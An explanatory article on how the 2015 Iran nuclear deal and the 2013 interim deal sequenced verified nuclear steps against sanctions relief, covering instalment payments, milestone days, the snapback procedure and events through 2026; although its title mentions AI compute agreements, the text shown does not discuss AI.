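# Verification before sanctions relief: how the 2015 Iran nuclear deal ordered its steps, and what that order could mean for AI compute agreements

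## What the 2015 deal exchanged and why the order mattered

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that Iran concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union's High Representative for foreign affairs also took part. The parties call the group that negotiated with Iran the E3/EU+3, while American writers usually call it the P5+1. Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on its nuclear work, most of them for ten to fifteen years. In return, the other parties agreed to lift the economic sanctions they had imposed over that work. Most of the relief had to wait until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites around the world, reported that Iran had finished a fixed list of steps. The IAEA did so on 16 January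 2016, which the parties call Implementation Day.

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), whose full text the United States Institute of Peace put online, the parties describe their commitments as "voluntary measures" and add that the agreement sets no precedent for any other state. They named no court that could order a party to comply, and disputes went to a Joint Commission of Iran, the six states and the EU.

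### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. Only the lighter one, uranium-235, readily sustains the chain reaction that a reactor or a bomb needs, and it makes up about 0.7% of the total. Enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas (uranium hexafluoride, or UF6) at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many of them together in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas on to the next.

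Counting atoms shows that uranium enriched to 20% is closer to the 90% or so that weapon designers want than the percentages make it seem. In a simplified example, a cascade starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235, and loses none of those 7.

| Enrichment level | Heavier atoms left beside the 7 | Heavier atoms already removed | Where the level comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
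| 0.7% | 993 | 0 | natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 184 | 809 | Iran's ceiling under the JCPOA |
| 20% | 28 | 965 | Iran again from January 2021 |
| 60% | about 5 | about 988 | Iran from April 2021 |
| 90% | under 1 | about 992 | weapons-grade |

A state that owns a stock of 20% or 60% uranium has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, even though real cascades lose some uranium-235 in their waste and the effort does not track the atom count exactly. This is why negotiators cared about the size of Iran's stockpile as well as its purity. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) estimates that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work.

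Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, for ten years. Before the deal, it had over 16,000 centrifuges installed there. Iran also agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of that enriched uranium as UF6, and do no enrichment at Fordow, a smaller underground plant.

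The other route to a bomb uses plutonium made in a reactor. When uranium fuel sits in a working reactor, some of its heavier atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel for use in a bomb, a step called reprocessing. Iran had nearly finished a 40-megawatt reactor at Arak designed to use heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen), which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium. Chin and Lincy judged that its original design would have yielded weapon quantities of plutonium. Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor to a different design, ship its spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime, and do no reprocessing for fifteen years.

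Limits on known plants mean little if a state can build secret ones. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that Iran agreed to apply, gives inspectors access to more places, including uranium mines, and lets them visit undeclared sites on short notice. The JCPOA went further by having the IAEA monitor Iran's output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20, so a secret plant would need secret supplies of both. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, five of the eight votes on the Joint Commission could overrule it within 24 days of the IAEA's request. The United States, the three European states and the EU held five votes between them,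 so Iran, Russia and China together could not have blocked a visit that the others wanted.

### Three layers of sanctions

Iran was under sanctions from the UN, the EU and the United States. From 2006 onwards, the UN Security Council had passed resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme that required all member states to restrict nuclear and missile trade with Iran and freeze the assets of listed people and firms. The EU barred its companies from buying Iranian oil, insuring Iranian cargoes or moving money to and from Iranian banks, and it cut those banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments.

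US primary sanctions bar US persons from dealing with Iran. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign companies and individuals that do so. An Asian refiner that buys Iranian crude, for example, risks losing its access to American banks even if the purchase is legal in its own country. On Implementation Day the United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions on Iran's financial and energy sectors. It kept the primary ones, with a few exceptions such as sales of passenger aircraft and imports of Iranian carpets and foodstuffs, so American oil companies remained barred from doing business in Iran.

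The EU promised to "terminate" its economic sanctions, whereas the United States promised to "cease the application" of its own. Chin and Lincy note that it did so by executive waiver. A waiver leaves the law on the books, so Iran was dismantling equipment in exchange for a U.S. suspension that a later president could end by signing an order.

### Who moves first

The two sides could not carry out their halves of the exchange at the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran loses 40 by taking the nuclear steps and the other parties (the powers) gain 100, while the powers lose 40 by lifting sanctions and Iran gains 100. Each side can perform or withhold.

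| | Powers lift sanctions | Powers keep sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Iran takes the steps | Iran 60, powers 60 | Iran −40, powers 100 |
| Iran takes no steps | Iran 100, powers −40 | Iran 0, powers 0 |

Each side gains 60 from the full exchange compared with no deal. If Iran removes its centrifuges first, the powers gain 100, and lifting sanctions would reduce that to 60, so they keep the sanctions. Iran foresees this and leaves its centrifuges running. If relief comes first, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Acting on the same day does not help by itself, because each side still does better by 40 if it withholds, whatever the other does. A simultaneous swap works only if each party can inspect what it will receive before giving up what it holds, but cutting back a nuclear programme takes months, while issuing a waiver takes an afternoon.

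*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the classic account of this trap in international relations. Fearon defines a commitment problem as a situation where states cannot reach a bargain that all of them prefer because at least one would have an incentive to renege on it. A court can enforce a contract within a country, but no such authority exists between states. Fearon was explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and his argument needs only a short extension to cover sanctions relief. He also identified a separate obstacle, private information, which arises because each government knows things about itself that it has reasons to misrepresent. The two obstacles call for different remedies. Inspectors can tell the powers whether Iran has removed its centrifuges, but they cannot make the powers lift sanctions or keep them lifted.

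One remedy for the commitment problem is to divide the exchange into small steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they divide the sum into many small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them. In the invented example, the giver would lose 4 and the receiver would gain 10 with each of ten equal instalments. If Iran goes first in every round, it never risks more than 4, rather than 40. If the powers accept its first instalment and give nothing in return, they save 4 but lose nine further rounds worth 6 each.

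Nothing follows the tenth round, so the powers have no reason to pay the last 4. Iran, expecting that, skips its own last step, which makes the ninth round the final one, and the whole exchange can unravel backwards in the same way. *Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2019) approaches this problem through the old puzzle of when to pay a ferryman. A passenger who pays on boarding may never get across, and one who has already stepped ashore has no reason to pay. The paper's answer is to pay at the dock, before the ferryman lets the passenger off. Letting the passenger off then takes the ferryman almost no effort, but the passenger can't get ashore without it. More generally, equal instalments are a poor design, because the pieces should shrink over time until the last is too small to be worth cheating over.

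The proof assumes that every player sees every past move and that nobody can take a move back. The first assumption would have failed without the IAEA, because the powers could not have watched Iran's plants themselves. The second did not hold, since Iran could reinstall centrifuges and Washington could reimpose sanctions.

Each piece of a deal must also be observable. Schelling points out that where performance is hard to observe, the parties may have to write the bargain in terms of something they can observe, with arbitrary limits if need be. An inspector can count 5,060 centrifuges but cannot directly observe peaceful intentions. *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026) describes how looser wording undermined Iran's earlier agreements with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment activities, but it believed it could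 keep making centrifuge parts and UF6, and the Europeans disagreed. The deal collapsed in less than a year. Its 2004 successor failed over the phrase "objective guarantees", which the Europeans, but not Iran, took to mean an end to Iranian enrichment. Acton contrasts both with the 159-page JCPOA, which he judges to have worked. Chin and Lincy were less positive in 2017. They found Iran largely within the limits, but it had twice exceeded the cap on heavy water and was disputing that the cap was binding.

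Under the JCPOA, Iran moved first, in one large block, and the main sanctions relief followed on the day the inspectors confirmed its work. Iran had to do that work in the three months after the deal formally took effect in October 2015. The text has the UN, EU and US measures take effect "simultaneously with the IAEA-verified implementation" of Iran's steps, which ties relief to the completion of the work. An interim deal in 2013 had already brought limited relief, and the parties scheduled a further, smaller round for 2023.

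Iran's willingness to go first makes more sense than the table above suggests, because the game continued after Implementation Day. Each year, Iran had to keep to the limits and the powers had to keep the sanctions lifted. Iran could still withhold its restraint, because its surplus centrifuges were stored at Natanz, under IAEA seal but within reach. Some of what it gave up was harder to recover, notably the core of the Arak reactor, which it filled with concrete. The limits also had an end date, and as it approached, both sides would have fewer years of restraint and relief left to lose.

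### From 2013 to December 2026

Iran and the six powers signed the interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, on 24 November 2013, and the JCPOA followed on 14 July 2015. It took formal effect on 18 October 2015, and relief began on 16 January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA had verified Iran's compliance, according to Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* (2022). Iran began to breach the limits in May 2019 and reached 60% enrichment in April 2021. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran shut inspectors out of them. That August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" procedure, which brought UN sanctions back into force in late September. The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February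 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. A ceasefire came in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, which soon unravelled over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Sources disagree on whether the war is over. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the memorandum as its end, while Nakhoul and Irish's *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) referred on 17 November to "nearly nine months of war", with a US naval blockade still in place. Trump said on 12 November that the United States needed no deal. The next day the IAEA reported that vehicles were moving regularly near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its most enriched uranium, and asked for access. According to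 Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has asked what an agreement would be worth if the other side broke it two months later. On 1 December Qatar, one of the mediators, said that contacts were continuing. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Qatar tiếp tục nỗ lực khôi phục hòa đàm Mỹ* (2026) attributed the deadlock to the order of steps, without naming the assessments it relied on. It reported that Iran first wants an end to the fighting, its frozen assets and sanctions relief, while Washington first wants the strait open and the highly enriched uranium handed over.

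## The 2013 interim deal: a freeze for limited relief

Iran and the six powers had also disagreed in 2013 about who should move first, and they avoided the problem by starting with a small deal. The four-page Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), concluded in Geneva on 24 November 2013, covered six months and could be renewed if both sides agreed. Iran would freeze most of its nuclear programme and dispose of its 20% enriched uranium gas. In return, the powers would suspend a few sanctions and let Iran have a fixed sum of its own money in instalments. Both sides meant to use the six months to negotiate a full settlement. Richard Nephew, one of the negotiators, recalls in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026) that they realised early on they could not settle everything at once. He recommends the JPOA's narrow terms to anyone trying to improve on the 2026 memorandum.

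### What each side gave

Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013), Iran mostly promised to keep its nuclear program at its existing level. The table includes details that the parties settled in January 2014.

| Part of the programme | What Iran agreed to do for six months | What inspectors gained |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Enrich nothing above 5% and disconnect the linked cascades that made 20% uranium | Daily access to camera records at Natanz and Fordow |
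| 20% uranium gas | Dilute half to 5% or less within three months and convert the rest to oxide within six | Monthly IAEA reports on progress |
| 5% uranium gas | Convert newly enriched gas to oxide and finish with less than 7,650 kg | Monthly IAEA reports on progress |
| Centrifuges | Install no more, leave the idle ones idle and build only replacements for damaged machines | Access to the workshops that make rotors and assemble centrifuges |
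| Arak reactor | Bring in no fuel or heavy water, install no remaining parts, and make or test no more fuel | Monthly visits and updated design information |
| Other sites | Open no new enrichment sites and do no reprocessing | Descriptions of nuclear sites, and access to uranium mines and mills |

The 20% stock mattered most because it was the closest to weapons grade. Centrifuges can enrich uranium only as a gas, so uranium oxide, a solid, must be converted back into UF6 gas before it can be enriched further. Iran promised not to build a line to do this.

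Diluting the other half meant mixing it with less enriched uranium. If natural uranium is used, diluting each kilogram from 20% to 5% takes about 3.5 kg of it and produces about 4.5 kg of 5% material. The dilution therefore added to a stock that Iran was also supposed to stop growing. A reporter raised this on the day the deal began, and a US official replied that Iran would have to convert enough of its 5% gas to finish below the cap, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran and Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014).

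The largest item of relief was access to $4.2 billion of Iran's oil revenue. Foreign refiners still paid for Iranian crude, but sanctions kept most of the money in restricted accounts abroad. The powers also stopped pressing Iran's six remaining customers (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey) to buy less, which would hold exports at about 1 million barrels a day, down from 2.5 million in early 2012.

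The rest of the package was narrower. The United States and the EU suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in gold and other precious metals. The United States also suspended sanctions on supplies to Iran's car industry and agreed to license spare parts for the safety of passenger aircraft. Iran could use its money held abroad to buy food and medicine and to pay up to $400 million in tuition fees directly to universities.

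American companies remained barred from nearly all of this trade, and foreign companies had to begin and complete any transaction within the six months. *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014), from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, describes a firm that signs a contract on 25 January to sell car kits to Iran. The firm could face penalties if it delivers them on 25 July, five days after the period ends. The White House valued the whole package at $6–7 billion.

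The powers also promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions, but the Obama administration could not make that promise for Congress, where members were preparing a new sanctions bill. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had said that new sanctions would make Iran leave the talks. Obama said he would veto any such bill.

### Why it took two months to start

The November text covered what each side would do but gave few dates, so the parties still had to agree on the order. Their experts met in Vienna and then in Geneva, with IAEA staff present, and finished on 12 January 2014. US officials explained the result to reporters the next day in a call that Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan* (2014) reproduces. The experts had agreed what inspectors should expect to find at Natanz and Fordow, when Iran would hand over the information inspectors needed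 to enter its workshops, and which steps Iran had to take by the first day of implementation. The officials said parts of these understandings would stay confidential.

One dispute was over centrifuge research. Iran had agreed to "continue its safeguarded R&D practices", which left open whether it could install more test machines or make small amounts of uranium above 5%. The negotiators settled this by referring to the IAEA's November 2013 report. Iran could continue only the work that inspectors had already recorded, with the five centrifuge models they had listed. At the Natanz pilot plant, Iran was feeding natural uranium through test machines and then remixing the enriched output with the waste, so it collected no enriched uranium. Because the negotiators relied on an existing IAEA record, they didn't have to write a new definition of research. Iran's agreements with the Europeans had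 broken down over wording of that kind a decade earlier.

The talks also stalled when the US State and Treasury departments added names to their sanctions lists. American officials maintained that they had promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions, but had never promised to stop enforcing existing ones.

The hardest question was the order of nuclear steps and relief. In the Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014), the nuclear specialist Gary Samore explains that Iran wanted relief early and nuclear limits late, while the powers wanted the reverse. The negotiators separated the steps that either side could undo within days from those that were difficult or impossible to undo. They scheduled the first group for the first day and spread the second over six months.

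On the morning of 20 January, the IAEA reported that Iran had stopped enriching above 5%, disconnected the linked cascades and begun diluting its 20% gas. The powers reviewed the report and suspended the trade sanctions the same day. They released no money that day because they first wanted to be sure that Iran had begun to carry out its commitments. If the talks had collapsed, Iran could have reconnected its cascades and the powers could have restored the sanctions within days.

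### Eight payments in six months

The instalments covered the steps that each side could not easily reverse. Iran would have to repeat the enrichment work to recover uranium it had diluted, and the powers could not recall money Iran had spent. OFAC set out the following schedule for 2014.

| Date | Payment ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | What the payment depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 550 | 550 | The date |
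| 1 March | 450 | 1,000 | IAEA confirms that Iran has diluted half of the required amount |
| 7 March | 550 | 1,550 | The date |
| 10 April | 550 | 2,100 | The date |
| 15 April | 450 | 2,550 | IAEA confirms that Iran has diluted all of the required amount |
| 14 May | 550 | 3,100 | The date |
| 17 June | 550 | 3,650 | The date |
| 20 July | 550 | 4,200 | IAEA confirms that Iran has met all its commitments |

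Three of the payments had a verification gate, a rule that releases a benefit only after a named body confirms that named steps are done. Two of these payments, worth $900 million together, depended on dilution. The five payments tied to dates came to $2.75 billion, about two-thirds of the total. OFAC made the entire schedule conditional on Iran keeping its commitments, so a bad monthly IAEA report could have stopped any payment. But Iran could receive those five by keeping up the freeze, without completing any new steps.

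When Iran was due to finish diluting in April, the powers still held $1.65 billion, and Iran still had uranium to convert to oxide. A US official said on the 13 January call that the powers had kept back enough for the later months to preserve their leverage. Samore points out that either side could stop at any time and still have something left to trade.

The final $550 million came due only after Iran had done its part, so the powers could have withheld it. They would have gained very little, since the money was already Iran's, and they would probably have ended the negotiations for a full settlement. The prospect of a larger deal gave both sides a reason to complete the last round, which is otherwise the weakest point of an exchange in instalments.

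The United States controlled the payments through the foreign banks that held Iran's money. A bank risked US sanctions if it released an instalment without written permission from the US government. If the IAEA reported a breach, the United States could stop the next payment by withholding permission.

The Arms Control Association, which tracked each commitment, reported that the powers released all eight instalments, the first from funds in Japan. It also noted reports of difficulty transferring parts of the early payments to Iranian banks. According to VOA, Iran's official news agency said the first payment had gone into an Iranian central bank account in Switzerland.

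### Extensions until January 2016

The parties had no final deal by 20 July 2014, so they extended the JPOA to 24 November. The powers kept the suspensions in place and agreed to release another $2.8 billion over the four months, the same $700 million a month as before. In return, Iran agreed to make 25 kg of its 20% oxide into fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, and to turn about three tonnes of uranium enriched to less than 2% back into natural uranium. In Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), the US government explains that fuel would be even harder than oxide to turn into bomb material, and that inspectors would more easily notice an attempt.

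In November 2014 the parties extended the deal again, to 30 June 2015. The monthly sum stayed at $700 million, or almost $5 billion over the seven months, according to a source Al-Monitor (2014) described as having been in touch with the negotiating teams. Iran agreed to make another 35 kg of oxide into fuel and to accept limits on testing its advanced centrifuges. It also agreed to let inspectors visit its centrifuge workshops twice as often, without notice, and to forgo other methods of enrichment, including lasers. Over all three periods, the powers had agreed to release about $11.9 billion by the end of June 2015.

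Iran had to do something new to keep the same monthly income, which worked in the powers' favour. But each extension also gave Iran several more months of payments without requiring it to remove a centrifuge.

In the last extensions, the parties added seven days on 30 June 2015, three on 7 July, and three more on 10 July, according to the notices in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Guidance on the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015) and its successors. They concluded the JCPOA on 14 July.

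The freeze had to continue after that, because Iran would not finish the first steps of the new deal for another six months. The parties asked the IAEA to keep monitoring the JPOA, and it did so until 16 January 2016. Three days later, they wrote to the agency that the JPOA was no longer in effect. The Arms Control Association gives the end date as 18 October 2015, when the JCPOA formally took effect, but the IAEA's records support the January date.

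### What the inspectors found

According to the IAEA's closing report on the full two years, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared facility since 20 January 2014. It had diluted 108.4 kg of its gas enriched to 20% and fed another 100 kg into the conversion process. It had made no "further advances" at Natanz, Fordow or Arak, and had diluted about 4,118 kg of very low enriched gas to natural uranium. Inspectors had kept daily access to both enrichment plants.

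These findings are strong for the places inspectors could visit but weaker for anything Iran might have hidden, because Iran did not begin applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, until 16 January 2016. Samore had warned at the start that the limit on building centrifuges could be one of the hardest parts to check. Inspectors had to compare the number of machines Iran made with the number that broke, and a secret workshop or a hidden store of rotors would have made that comparison useless.

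The IAEA spent only €15.2 million on monitoring the interim deal and preparing for the JCPOA, according to its 2016 report *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Its regular budget covered €1.0 million, and 31 member states contributed the rest.

### Did the relief come too early?

US officials believed sanctions had pushed Iran to negotiate. Critics feared that easing them before a final deal would give Iran less reason to make larger concessions. In April 2014, Matan Shamir of United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group, said Iran was on course to receive at least three times the relief the White House had predicted. He estimated that Iran had earned an extra $7.33 billion from crude exports between November and February, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Releases Another $1 Billion to Iran*.

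The administration replied that the relief was small next to what the remaining sanctions cost Iran. The White House's *First Step Understandings Regarding the Islamic Republic of Iran's Nuclear Program* compared the roughly $7 billion package with the $30 billion in oil revenue that Iran would lose over the same six months. The administration expected Iran's restricted funds abroad to grow, since nearly $15 billion of new oil income would go into them. US officials added in January that Iran needed $60–70 billion a year to pay for its imports.

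Both sets of figures came from people with a position to defend, and they measured different things. Shamir counted extra income from oil sales, while the White House assumed sales would stay level and left that income out. If exports rose, Iran gained more than the White House had forecast. But most of the extra money would have gone into restricted accounts, where Iran could spend it on approved purchases but could not freely bring it home. Iran still accepted much deeper cuts in July 2015, after more than a year of payments, so the relief had not removed its reason to bargain. It is impossible to test whether heavier sanctions would have won better terms.

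The administration also replied that the programme had stopped growing. Without the deal, it argued, Iran could have started thousands more centrifuges, fuelled the Arak reactor and built up more than a bomb's worth of 20% uranium. The IAEA's reports show that Iran did none of those things while the JPOA was in force, though they cannot show whether it would have done them without the deal.

The freeze left Iran with the centrifuges it already had. On the day the deal began, a reporter cited an estimate by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, that when the six months ended, Iran could still produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon in three months. The US official who answered neither confirmed nor disputed the figure, and said the arrangement would keep the situation from getting worse. The powers left the removal of centrifuges to the JCPOA, under which a single large release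 in January 2016 replaced the monthly instalments.

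## The five milestone days and what each one triggered

The parties set out the order of their steps in *Annex V*, a six-page document available from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). It names five days and the duties attached to each, without adding to or reducing anyone's commitments.

| Day | Trigger | Iran's duty | EU and US duty | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | The negotiators conclude the text | Start arranging the new inspections with the IAEA | Endorse the deal, with Iran, and send the Security Council a draft resolution | None on sanctions |
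| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Calendar: 90 days after the Council endorses the deal, or earlier if all agree | Tell the IAEA it will apply the Additional Protocol from Implementation Day; do its part in the inquiry into past work | The EU adopts a regulation and the US issues waivers, both to take effect on Implementation Day | The JCPOA takes effect; sanctions stay |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Verified event: the IAEA reports that Iran has completed the listed nuclear steps | Complete the steps | The EU ends most economic sanctions; the US stops applying most secondary sanctions | Seven earlier UN resolutions end and a shorter list of UN restrictions begins |
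| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day or the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, whichever is earlier | Seek ratification of the Additional Protocol | The EU ends its proliferation sanctions; the US seeks laws to end the sanctions it had only suspended | UN missile restrictions and asset freezes lapse |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Calendar, with a condition: ten years after Adoption Day, provided the old UN sanctions have not returned | None | The EU ends its remaining measures | Resolution 2231 ends and the Council closes the file |

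### Dates, events and findings

Adoption Day came on 18 October 2015, 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal. It did not depend on anyone judging Iran's conduct. The wait gave the US Congress and Iran's parliament time to review the deal.

Adoption Day lifted no sanctions, but the EU and the United States used it to put the legal measures for later relief in place. This gave Iran, which had to act first, some protection. Once the EU regulation and the US waivers had been issued, the powers could no longer withhold relief simply by delaying. They would have had to cancel the measures openly, after an IAEA report confirming that Iran had done its part.

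Implementation Day had no fixed date, so if Iran worked slowly, it waited longer for relief. The negotiators made one exception by giving Iran another year after Implementation Day to finish part of the work at Fordow, which meant the powers released the main relief before Iran had completed all the required work.

Transition Day, which triggered the second round of sanctions relief, was set for October 2023 or the date the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, whichever was earlier. The Broader Conclusion is a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. It is much harder to reach than a count of centrifuges, because inspectors must also be satisfied that the country has no undeclared material. The finding could only bring relief forward, since relief fell due in October 2023 even without it. To make relief depend on the finding, the negotiators would have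 had to write "whichever is later".

The duties for Transition Day were weaker. Iran promised to "seek" ratification of the Additional Protocol, and the United States promised to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate", because neither president could guarantee how a legislature would vote.

The parties counted Transition Day and Termination Day from Adoption Day, but most of the nuclear limits from Implementation Day, three months later. The ten-year cap on centrifuges therefore ran until January 2026, and the fifteen-year limits on enrichment level and stockpile until January 2031. The UN's power to restore its sanctions would have expired on Termination Day, in October 2025, more than five years before the fifteen-year limits. After that, Iran would still have been committed to those limits, but the other parties would have had to respond to a breach with national sanctions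 or a new Council resolution.

### How Resolution 2231 released sanctions without a second vote

The Security Council's decisions on sanctions bound every UN member, unlike the voluntary measures in the JCPOA. The sanctions paragraphs of the Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* open with the words "Decides, acting under Article 41", the article of the UN Charter that covers measures short of armed force. The Council used weaker language for the deal itself, endorsing it and urging its full implementation.

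In paragraph 5, the Council asked the IAEA's Director General to report "as soon as the IAEA has verified" that Iran had taken the listed steps. Under paragraph 7, the seven earlier resolutions ended "upon receipt by the Security Council of the report from the IAEA". The Council therefore voted on the relief only once, in July 2015. When the report arrived in January 2016, no member could veto the relief or ask for better terms, and the IAEA's board did not have to approve the report first.

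Paragraph 7 also started the shorter list of restrictions in Annex B. For five years, states needed the Council's approval to sell Iran major conventional weapons. The same requirement lasted eight years for missile technology and ten for most nuclear-related goods. The Broader Conclusion would have ended the first two requirements early and eased the third. Chin and Lincy count 121 people and organisations on the UN's sanctions list before the deal. On Implementation Day, 36 came off the list, and the other 85 were to stay on it for up to eight years.

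Under paragraph 8, all of this would end "ten years after the JCPOA Adoption Day", and the Council would take Iran's nuclear programme off its agenda. But under paragraph 9, the terminations "shall not occur if the provisions of previous resolutions have been applied" again under the snapback procedure.

Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out that procedure. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on "a draft resolution to continue in effect the terminations". If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. Unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief, six of the seven earlier resolutions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day and "apply in the same manner as they applied before". The seventh, from June 2015,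 had only renewed the mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions.

The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States can end the relief alone by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China cannot prevent it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. If the Council had to vote to restore sanctions instead, Russia or China could veto that.

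Granting and reversing relief also required very different evidence. Iran received relief only after inspectors had checked a fixed list, but it could lose the UN part of that relief if one state believed it was in serious breach. An IAEA report could support that belief, but the Council did not require one. Snapback gave Iran no remedy, since it could only restore sanctions on Iran. If the powers withheld relief, Iran could stop carrying out its own commitments, and it had stated in the JCPOA that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so.

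A complaint was supposed to go through the deal's dispute procedure before it reached the Council. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle it. Then foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once had another 15 days, and the Commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion. Including the Council's 30 days, sanctions could return about 65 days after a complaint, unless the parties agreed to take longer. The complaining state could stop the process during the last 30 days by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. The Council also promised not to apply restored sanctions retroactively to contracts signed while the relief was in force, as long as the business was consistent with the deal.

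### Transition Day in October 2023

The IAEA had not reached the Broader Conclusion when the eight years ended, so Transition Day fell on its calendar date, 18 October 2023. By then the United States had been out of the deal for five years and Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had announced in September that they would keep the sanctions they were due to lift. On 17 October, the Council of the EU decided to keep its measures against people and organisations involved in Iran's nuclear and missile work.

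The Europeans cited Iran's breaches as their reason for withholding the second round of relief, and relied on the dispute procedure they had begun in January 2020. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA gave them some basis, since it lets a participant treat an unresolved complaint as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". But the negotiators had not made this relief depend on a check of Iran's conduct, so Iran could point out that the date for it had passed.

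The other Transition Day duties were not met either. The US government had left the deal and sought no legislation to end its sanctions. Iran's parliament did not ratify the Additional Protocol. The UN's missile restrictions and asset freezes did lapse on 18 October 2023, because the Council had set their end date in Resolution 2231 eight years earlier and, unlike the steps that failed, they needed no further decision by any government.

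### The use of snapback in 2025

Termination Day would remove the snapback option for good. Snapback takes 30 days, so the Europeans had to start it by about the middle of September 2025. In July they offered to postpone the deadline. According to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative said they had asked Iran in return to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium stockpile and return to serious negotiations. Iran did not accept. In a letter of 8 August, published by the UK government, the three European countries said they were prepared to trigger snapback if there was no solution or extension by the end of the month.

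They notified the Council on 28 August. In a statement published by the German Foreign Office, their ministers said Iran held more than nine "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA uses that term for roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. The ministers added that the IAEA could not account for the stock. Inspectors had lost access after the Israeli and American bombing in June.

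The Council voted on 19 September, 22 days after the notification. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the relief, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without the veto. The E3 later took the result as proof that most of the Council saw Iran's programme as a threat to international security. Some of the nine also gave other reasons. Slovenia's representative, for example, said he wanted to send a message that "a reset is urgently needed".

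According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a rival draft from China and Russia was already circulating when the Europeans sent their notification. It would have extended the ten-year deadline by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council rejected it on 26 September by the same count. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* summarises the debate, which was mainly about who should move first. Russia argued that Iran had already made serious progress on the European conditions, notably by signing an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France answered that Iran still would not disclose the location of about 450 kg of enriched uranium, a disclosure France called "a minimal demand". Denmark and Slovenia objected that the draft gave Iran more time without setting conditions. China wanted the extra time first, so that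 diplomacy could produce the steps.

The old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September, which was 8 p.m. in New York. This is why UN press summaries give the date as 27 September and the E3 give it as 28 September. The EU restored its own sanctions on 29 September.

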